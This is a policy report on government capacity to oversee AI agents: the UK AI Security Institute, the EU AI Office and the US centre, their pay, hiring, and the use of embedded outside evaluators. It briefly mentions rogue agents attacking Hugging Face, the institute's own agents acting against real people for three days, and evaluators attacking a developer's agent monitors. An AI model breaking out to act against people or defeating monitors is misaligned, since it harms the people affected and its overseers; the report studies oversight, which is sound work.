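British politicians have begun to question the voluntary approach. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and which incidents they had to report. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), asked for a reply by 18 September. In October Narayan announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill so that organisations identify and report serious incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises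 greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to essential-service operators that suffer an attack.

In an investigation, the owner of a website can report that something broke in, but the company that ran the agent has the transcripts. The Australian government learned of the access to its Medicare portal only when OpenAI told it.

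Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the UK's 2026 Budget also set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. That is about as much as the US centre receives in five years. Even with excellent investigators, the unit would depend on companies to volunteer transcripts unless it had a legal power to obtain them, just as UK AISI depends on companies to volunteer access to models.

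The EU's shortage is probably the harder of the two to fix. A parliament can create a legal power that starts on a chosen date, but the office would have to compete for experienced evaluators with the companies it supervises.

### The US centre in 2026

The American body is part of the Commerce Department and tests models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

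The centre has also had two directors leave in 2026. The first lost the job in April, within days of being hired. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. Raman already ran the centre's parent institute and now does both jobs. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

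By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The vacancy at the top may have contributed but does not fully explain the change, since UK AISI also listed an interim director in mid-2026 and kept publishing. The centre may still be testing models and sharing the results privately with companies and other agencies. But without published reports, outside scientists can no longer check its methods, and state regulators and foreign governments cannot use its findings.

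Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to see either while the centre publishes nothing. Regular publication would be a good safeguard, because officials would find it harder to soften findings that were already public.

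The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. On its own authority, the centre can only test AI systems, and only if the company that makes them gives it access.

The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed having independent auditors report to company boards, while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. Officials who verify an audit of an AI agent need the same skills as the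 auditor, and the centre is the obvious place to find people with those skills.

If the centre used computing at the same rate as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, its entire annual budget would cover about 150 days, with nothing left for staff.

A bill in Congress would give the centre a basis in law and more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of what UK AISI gets now. That amount is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew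 a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

The tight cap on experts could matter as much as the $100 million. The centre could buy computing and hire contractors, but it might have too few experts of its own to judge the contractors' work. Legal status would make it harder for an administration to rename or abolish the centre, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to appoint a director or publish a report unless the final text required it.

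Obernolte is also working on a broader bill that would combine the centre's legal status with rules that override many state AI laws. If the two are tied together, the centre's future could depend on a dispute over state laws that has little to do with testing. As of 8 November, the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

### National regulators

The AI Office will never oversee most of the agents that businesses use. National authorities are responsible for an agent that runs on another company's model, as the airline's does, unless the agent is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines.

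Germany has given the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It will supervise, co-ordinate and take complaints, while the financial regulator BaFin will handle AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Ireland plans a similar arrangement, in which a national AI Office co-ordinates existing regulators. These authorities' workload should grow sharply when the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027, so they have about a year to find people who can test agents.

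The UK has no AI Act, but it has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI. Three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they considered the law largely adequate for dealing with discrimination by AI systems, but that they lacked money and staff and so mostly reacted to problems after the event.

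The equality commission is the regulator that would act if an agent turned away disabled customers. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a cut of 35 percent. UK AISI, which finds out what new models can do, has an annual budget nearly four times as large.

Public bodies seldom tell Parliament that they have enough money, so the regulators' evidence warrants some caution. It also concerned human rights, and "the law is adequate" is a narrower claim than it sounds. The three regulators' powers apply to how organisations use AI, and none of them can approve or refuse a new AI product before it goes on sale. Extra money would help the equality commission investigate an employer whose agent rejects older applicants, but it would not let any of the regulators inspect the underlying model.

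### One AI regulator or stronger sector regulators?

Committee members were strongly interested in a dedicated AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, another large industry that does much good and can do great damage. She argued that no developed country would be without a medicines regulator.

The shortage of specialists is a reason to concentrate them in a single body. If the UK divided 100 technical staff equally among 13 regulators, each would get seven or eight. A team of that size could test one agent properly, but it would struggle to investigate an incident at the same time and would lose much of its knowledge if two people left. A single body can also build a test environment once and use it for banks, airlines and hospitals. European data protection illustrates the risks of spreading enforcement across many bodies. Christoph notes that enforcement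 by 27 national authorities was slow and fragmented, and that critics called some of them underfunded and inconsistent.

Sector regulators can also leave gaps in oversight. No sector regulator was the obvious one to oversee the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the cause was in a developer's own test environment. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, asked Parliament for compulsory audits and easier information sharing, so that technology companies could not play regulators off against each other.

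The regulators who gave evidence in February preferred a body to co-ordinate them. They argued mainly that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the people who know a sector are best placed to regulate its use in that sector. The government agrees. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that regulation should mostly apply at the point where organisations use AI, and that the government would help regulators build their capabilities (answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

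This argument is strong for everyday failures. Whether the airline's agent should have refunded a customer depends on consumer law and the airline's policy, which a central AI regulator would have to learn from scratch. Some sector regulators are also well ahead. The Financial Conduct Authority already has plans for its own supervisory agents, and moving its AI staff to a new body would delay that work. The comparison with medicines is also limited, because a drug does much the same thing in every hospital, while an agent's risk changes with each tool a deployer adds.

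Creating a new regulator would also take time. In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham's government abolished the UK science ministry and moved its work to a new department. Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that any such organisation would take 12 months to get going, which he called "an eternity in AI". Computer Weekly reports that he also asked for reassurance that UK AISI would keep its momentum. A country that built an AI regulator from nothing could expect at least as long a delay.

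Much of this dispute is about where specialists should work and who should hold powers over the use of AI, and these can be decided separately. Specialists should mostly be in one place, because there are too few to spread across regulators and they learn from each other's failed tests. Sector regulators can keep their powers over the use of AI if each has at least one or two people who can tell the central team what to test and understand what it finds. The UK could do this without creating a new body by having UK AISI test agents for the regulators.

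That would leave nobody with authority over developers. UK AISI itself could have that authority, but when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister pointed to the existing regulators (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A good reason to hesitate over giving it these powers is that a developer's engineers may speak less freely to an evaluator whose notes could lead to a fine. A separate enforcement body would solve this only if companies believed that the institute's findings would not reach it, but in a serious case those findings should reach it. The EU puts its testers and enforcers in the same office, so its experience over the next few years should show how much this reduces co-operation.

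### Why headcount is a poor measure

Perhaps only a few of UK AISI's 100 technical staff test agents at any one time. The institute also studies how AI influences people, how to make models follow their developers' intentions, and how society can become more resilient. The EU AI Office's 140 staff include many lawyers, economists and policy analysts. The UK almost certainly has more people who can run an agent evaluation, even though the EU's total is larger.

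Some specialists cannot use all of their knowledge at work because they lack security clearance. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that clearance in the UK is slow and restrictive, and can prevent experts who have not lived there long from contributing in classified settings. For example, a researcher who knows how an agent could exploit a weakness in a power grid may be unable to attend a classified meeting about it.

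Staff numbers are also a poor measure of how well a body manages its own risks. UK AISI had its 100 specialists in July 2026, when its agents acted against real people on the internet for about three days before anyone noticed.

The institute's count of tested models is not much more informative. The minister put it at over 30 in October 2025, and the annual report published in July 2026 still put it at more than 30. The institute must have tested other models in between, so the figure can't show how fast it works. The government also declines to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This may be for commercial or security reasons, but it means Parliament cannot easily find out which releases went untested.

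Expertise inside a public body is of limited use to legislators if they can't question the experts. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that its July request to meet the institute went unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date it was then offered fell in a recess.

Governments could publish better measures without revealing secrets. For each major release, they could state whether their evaluators had access, how many days before release it began, and whether it included a version without safeguards. They could also report how many agent incidents they investigated and how many of those investigations obtained complete transcripts. A year later, they could add how often developers changed a product because of the evaluators' findings. A team of 20 with early access might well prompt more of these changes than a team of 100 that receives the model on release day.

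## Why is it hard to recruit and keep these specialists, and what helps?

Public bodies have to compete for good evaluators with the companies whose agents those evaluators would test, and the companies pay far more. Governments also hire slowly, restrict who may apply, offer short contracts and sometimes ignore what their specialists find. Some of these problems would cost much less to fix than the pay gap.

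### What the jobs pay

Gardhouse and colleagues compiled base pay for technical roles, mostly senior ones, at four kinds of employer.

| Employer | Base pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | $52,000–109,000 | Official Commission salary grades |
| UK AISI, London | $126,000–175,000 | Civil service pay bands and the institute's own salary ranges |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | No source given |
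| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, European offices | $241,000–422,000 | Salary reports on the websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi |

METR's lowest salary is nearly twice the AI Office's highest. Some company roles pay more than $724,000, and the company figures leave out shares.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Glassdoor and Levels.fyi depend on what employees choose to report, and METR is American and recruits in a different labour market. EU staff also pay very little tax, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* points out, so the gap in take-home pay between Brussels and London is smaller than the gap in the table. Transformer found a similar range, $55,000 to $120,000, in the office's job adverts in 2025.

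The UK range may be too low. It matches the institute's top three pay levels in August 2026, £105,000 to £145,000, if a pound is worth about $1.20. At Transformer's rate of $1.35, those salaries are $142,000 to $196,000. However, the UK range leaves out the institute's two lower levels, which start at £65,000.

The AI Office pays lawyers and policy officers on the same scale as engineers. UK AISI instead reserves higher salaries for the people who are hardest to find. It pays its policy staff only $49,000 to $74,000, less than many of them could earn in Brussels.

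The EU could afford to do the same. The top of the UK range is $66,000 above the top of the EU range. Raising pay by that amount for all 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit would cost about $2.6 million a year. The Commission's pay scales are the harder problem. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that they leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

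### An allowance on top of a civil service salary

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets around the government's pay scales by splitting each salary in two. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert offers a civil service base salary plus a "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base only.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
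|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly as large as the base salary, but only the base counts toward the pension. The institute therefore contributes £21,600, whereas the same percentage of the full £145,000 would be £42,000. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises total pay by at least £10,000 but adds nothing to the pension. This arrangement suits researchers who plan to stay for three years better than those who plan to stay for twenty.

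The UK government has a separate pay framework for digital and data staff, but the institute places this job outside it because the work needs deep technical knowledge of frontier AI.

It is hard to say how much the allowance has helped. Transformer reported that at least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, but one of the office's early safety hires had come from UK AISI. UK AISI also started with more than twice the AI Office's funding, could hire from nearly any country for many technical roles, and had permission to skip much of the usual bureaucracy. Any of these advantages could explain its faster growth. The allowance is still the most promising of the pay remedies, because a public body has used it while recruiting the kind of people that agent oversight needs.

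### Who may apply, and how long it takes

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest in about 40 jobs enforcing the AI Act in 2027. It covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the 40 will test anything. An evaluator who wants one of these jobs has to:

- be an EU citizen with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another
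- register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form
- wait for a vacancy that matches their profile
- pass a multiple-choice test on a computer, and possibly an interview
- accept a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total

Passing the test does not guarantee an offer, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if its budget changes. The contract's legal category is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although these staff will investigate some of the world's largest companies.

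Specialists with other offers are unlikely to wait through a slow hiring process. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while the AI Office processed their applications. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. Pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slowed hiring further. Baneth doubted that any formal rule required this balance, which suggests that the Commission could relax it without new legislation.

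The citizenship rule is probably a bigger obstacle. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of those people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The UK is more open about nationality, but security clearance can still exclude people who moved there recently. The programme manager must obtain clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK. A French engineer who moved to London last year could be eligible for the job and still not get it. The institute might reduce the problem by keeping some work open to staff without that clearance, such as testing models that anyone can download.

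Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined more than 56,000 US federal adverts for technical jobs since 2016 and found that just under 3 percent mentioned AI skills. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such adverts. They have posted only 160 for full-time roles since the start of 2025. A third of the AI adverts used a faster hiring route, compared with 17 percent of other technical adverts.

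These figures count adverts, and one advert can lead to several hires or none. Brookings was studying how agencies adopt AI, so most of the jobs probably have nothing to do with oversight. Brookings also noticed that some recent adverts for people to speed up AI adoption did not mention AI or technology. An oversight body could easily make the same mistake, and a security researcher searching for work on agents would then miss its advert.

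Brookings also describes how governments can lose people they have just recruited. Many of the AI specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025. Probation can last up to three years, and staff are easier to dismiss during it. Brookings could not establish how many of the specialists lost their jobs because they were on probation.

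### Why a specialist might accept less money

A public body can offer specialists some things besides pay that are hard to find elsewhere. The AI Security Institute advertises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. An evaluator working for one developer would seldom test its rivals' unreleased models. These advantages depend on other people's decisions, though, and the institute lost some of its early access for about three weeks in September 2026.

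The AI Office is weaker on computing. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how it would get enough computing power to evaluate the most capable models, and they warn that running sensitive tests on a commercial cloud could be risky. But the office can offer something UK AISI cannot, which is its new legal power to demand access.

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why anyone becomes an expert in a government job that pays less than the alternatives. The model follows one official and a legislature through two periods. The official can spend time and effort learning what will affect a policy's outcome, and can then allow for these circumstances instead of guessing. The legislature decides how much discretion the official gets, meaning how wide a range of policies they may choose from.

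Some officials care about the policy itself, and Gailmard and Patty call them "zealots". The "slackers" care only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell who is who. It also cannot pay extra for expertise. Because the outside job pays more in the second period, slackers always leave and never bother to learn. A zealot who has become an expert stays if

r + V₁(D₂) > w + qV₁(D₁) + (1 − q)V₀(D₁)

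The left side is the value of staying, and the right side is the value of leaving. Government pay is r, and outside pay is w. D₂ is the discretion that the legislature gives a proven expert, and D₁ is what it gives a newcomer. V₁ is how much the official values the policies that an expert would make with that discretion, and V₀ is the same for a non-expert. The chance that the successor also becomes an expert is q. The successor matters because an official who cares about a policy still cares about it after leaving.

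Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outside job pays £60,000 more and that the official values policies as if they were money. V₁(D₂) is £100,000, V₁(D₁) is £50,000, V₀(D₁) is £20,000, and q is one half. The policies made after the official leaves are then worth £35,000 to them on average, so they gain £65,000 by staying, slightly more than the pay they give up. If the legislature gives the expert no more discretion than a newcomer, the gain shrinks to £15,000, and the official leaves unless their pay rises by at least £45,000. Gailmard and Patty call discretion "a substitute for money, but only for zealots", meaning officials who care about policy.

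How long officials expect to stay also affects whether they acquire expertise. The model assumes that expertise is worth acquiring for two periods but not for one, so an official who expects to leave after the first does not invest in it.

The model applies only to expertise that loses some of its value when the official leaves. Skill in testing agents is portable, so people will acquire it without any promise of discretion, and it then raises the salary they can get elsewhere. The model better fits knowledge that a developer would pay much less for, such as which records a regulator may demand or what a particular developer tends to leave out of its reports.

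The model also implies that a body cannot expect its experts to be neutral if the people who stay are the ones who care most about policy. An AI oversight body with low pay and wide discretion might fill up with people with strong views on AI, whether they fear it or want it to spread. Publishing test methods would let outsiders check whether those views have affected the results.

### When nobody uses the findings

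Evaluators rarely choose policies. Their closest equivalent to policy discretion is control over what they test, how they word the results and whether the results reach anyone who might act on them. If this comparison holds, a body that ignores or buries findings loses its most committed specialists first, because they accepted lower pay for the sake of the work.

The US centre stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026, so it is an obvious place to look for this effect. Staff who cannot publish also lose the chance to build a reputation, and may reasonably worry about having nothing to show a future employer. But a tester whose confidential finding leads a company to fix a flaw may be happier than one whose public report changes nothing.

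Gailmard and Patty did not test the model on data, so this remains a prediction. A public body could check it cheaply by asking departing specialists whether they left more because of pay or because their work went unused. It could also tell its evaluators in writing what happened to each finding, which costs almost nothing and would be good practice even if the prediction is wrong.

### What short contracts cost

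Suppose a body has 20 posts for evaluators, takes six months to fill each vacancy, and needs another six months to train each new arrival. If people stay for two years, each post is filled by a trained person for 18 months out of every 30, so the body has 12 trained evaluators on average. If they stay for six years, it has about 17. If they still leave after two years but hiring takes half as long, it has only about 13.

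On these invented but plausible figures, keeping people is worth more than hiring them quickly. The EU's contracts allow six years, but a specialist who needs an extension after the first year may start looking for another job. Offering three years from the start would cost little if the budget for the post is secure.

Brookings recommends career ladders for government technologists and argues that retention bonuses cannot replace them. It also suggests "bridge" roles that let experienced technologists join policy or oversight teams while still doing technical work. Without such roles, an evaluator may have to give up technical work to be promoted.

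### The US Tech Force

The largest recent attempt to recruit government technologists is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025. It offers two-year jobs, mostly to early-career engineers. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tests applicants and gives agencies a shared list to hire from. Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, hoped to hire 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March.

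Only ten Tech Force hires had started work by May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). By November the programme had about 500 engineers, and Scott Kupor said it was going "really well" (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

A lack of applicants does not seem to have caused the delay. In a June memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including those for the Tech Force, were available to hire immediately. Agencies were not used to hiring from a central list, and their personnel offices were confused about which rules applied. A poor match between applicants and jobs may also have contributed. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience normally expected at their grade.

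The Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, which is high by government standards. The older US Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000. A recent graduate in the Tech Force can earn more than the most senior technical staff in the EU AI Office. The same person says it is an open question whether this will annoy more experienced colleagues.

The programme is bigger than its predecessors. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that the Biden administration's AI hiring drive hired about 250 people in a year and that the last Digital Corps class had 70. But almost 20,000 technology staff left the government in 2025, and 500 recruits would replace only about one in 40 of them. Federal News Network (2026) reports that IT management had one of the highest numbers of departures of any federal occupation.

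The programme's most useful lesson for agent oversight is about hiring. Central testing can produce a long list of candidates, but each agency still needs someone with the time and authority to hire them. Few engineers just out of university will have investigated an agent incident, and many of those who learn how will leave after two years. A bill in the House of Representatives would give technology fellows a quicker route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). If it passes, it could help agencies keep experienced fellows, which may improve oversight more than recruiting another 500 people.

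### Secondments and retraining

A secondment lets a public body borrow an experienced person without matching their salary permanently. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, agreed to train Tech Force recruits and lend some of their own managers. In May, three or four managers were in the process of joining, which is too few to judge whether secondment works.

In March the Justice Department approved a plan to let these managers keep their deferred compensation, which is pay their company has promised them for later. The arrangement has made ethics experts nervous, according to Nextgov/FCW. A manager whose future pay depends on an AI company's success should not help decide whether that company's agent is safe. Borrowing people from universities would avoid most of this conflict, though few academics have tested agents at the scale developers do.

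Retraining existing government staff avoids slow recruitment, and they often already have clearance and know the procedures. The record so far is discouraging. Nextgov/FCW reports that earlier US efforts to fill cybersecurity gaps this way stumbled, but gives no figures. Brookings found that government training in AI was useful but that staff had little time or incentive to take it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reports that OPM nevertheless told agencies in July 2026 to recruit technical talent or "upskill their existing workforce".

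Retraining is most likely to work for people who already have a related skill. A government penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses, could learn to read agents' transcripts by spending six months on real evaluations. A policy officer who takes a two-day course will understand an evaluator's report better but won't be able to write one. Governments need both kinds of training, but they shouldn't count people who have taken only the short course as specialists.

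### Does hiring from companies invite capture?

Hiring from industry can increase the risk of "capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. Many of the people best able to test agents come from the companies that build them. UK AISI's senior hires have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google. Many specialists will also want to return to industry. Kupor presented the chance to take skills to the private sector as an attraction of the Tech Force (from Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025)).

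An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it, or might try to impress it by finding a flaw that its own engineers missed. Gailmard and Patty's model allows for officials whose public service raises the salary they could earn outside government, through this "revolving door". It doesn't show whether such officials become lenient, because that depends on whether companies pay for skill or for favours.

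UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks within weeks of the model's release, despite relying on OpenAI for access. This is some evidence that a public body can publish unfavourable findings about a developer it depends on. But one report cannot rule out subtler influence, such as staff not proposing a test because it might upset a developer. A public list of planned tests, with reasons for any that the body dropped, would make such influence easier to detect.

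Conflict-of-interest rules can reduce the risk further, and they apply to the Commission's 2027 jobs. However, strict rules make recruitment harder, because many good candidates would refuse a job that bars them from working for any AI company for a year after they leave. Such a ban may cost each evaluator a year's salary at company rates, unless the regulator pays them during the wait.

Barring people from cases that involve a former employer does less harm, but it can still rule out much of what they could do. Almost all the widely used agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a former OpenAI engineer could be excluded from perhaps a third of the work, including the part they understand best. A reasonable compromise is to let them explain how the company's systems work while someone else designs the test and signs the result. Shares are easier to handle because recruits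 can sell them before starting. Deferred pay is harder because they can't sell what they haven't yet received, and anyone who keeps it should stay out of decisions that could affect its value.

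## Can outside evaluators and auditors supply the expertise instead?

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can use outside experts. Outsiders helped explain the attack on Hugging Face, and METR can pay salaries that UK AISI cannot. Outside experts could do most of the testing a public body needs, but the government would still need at least a few specialists of its own to decide what to test, judge whether the work is good and act on the result.

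Governments and companies are using or planning four ways to bring in outside experts. A company can invite an evaluator to test a model or review a document. It can embed evaluators, giving them desks and access inside the company for weeks or months. A law can require a company to hire an auditor. Or a public body can contract experts itself.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who grants access | Who receives the findings |
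|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | Sometimes the evaluator's own funders, while the company supplies computing | The company | The company | The company, and usually the public after redactions |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's funders or the company | The company | The company | The company, and the public to varying degrees |
| Legally required auditor (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty | State authorities, with a redacted summary for the public |
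| Expert contracted by the state (EU) | The public body | The public body | The developer, on a legal demand | The public body |

A public body controls the choice of evaluator and the questions only when it contracts the experts itself.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

An invited evaluator can get access to systems that the public never sees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR published a similar exercise that it carried out at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

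METR (2026) has also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. It published its original review alongside an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. However, outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal evaluations and a survey on the use of its models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish this evidence.

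METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could also review and edit the summary of METR's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version.

Many outside evaluators get less access than METR does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that they often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe levels of access. An official could use it to tell whether evaluators who found no problems had spent months with access to the model's raw reasoning or a week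 with the public product.

### What the companies promised, and what they have granted

Evaluators have often tested a model shortly before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have caught them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws this lesson and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators need to be inside the company to examine, as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

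In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

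Three of these agreements differ a lot in what they allow. The terms come from NDTV, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
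|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts |
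| What it may publish | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Two reports, subject to redactions, but OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable | A report on released models only; the full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This reporting is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know which questions went unanswered.

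Conversations with staff are a weak point. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these terms, the on-call staff who saw the alert of 27 June could not have told an assessor about it in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

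OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Standards are indeed lacking, but Anthropic offered broader terms a month earlier without them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the company in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) for setting different terms for each assessor and controlling much of what they can examine. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

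Some evaluators also have business with the company they examine. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of overlap.

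Anthropic also has lower tiers of access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. "Embedded" and "independent" can describe very different arrangements, so an official who receives a report needs to see the contract it was written under.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

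It is too early to judge what embedded evaluators find. Transluce's staff were not due to start until December, and under their agreement, Transluce and OpenAI anticipate a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They committed to independent outside assessment, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its use of four assessors supports its commitments under the accord.

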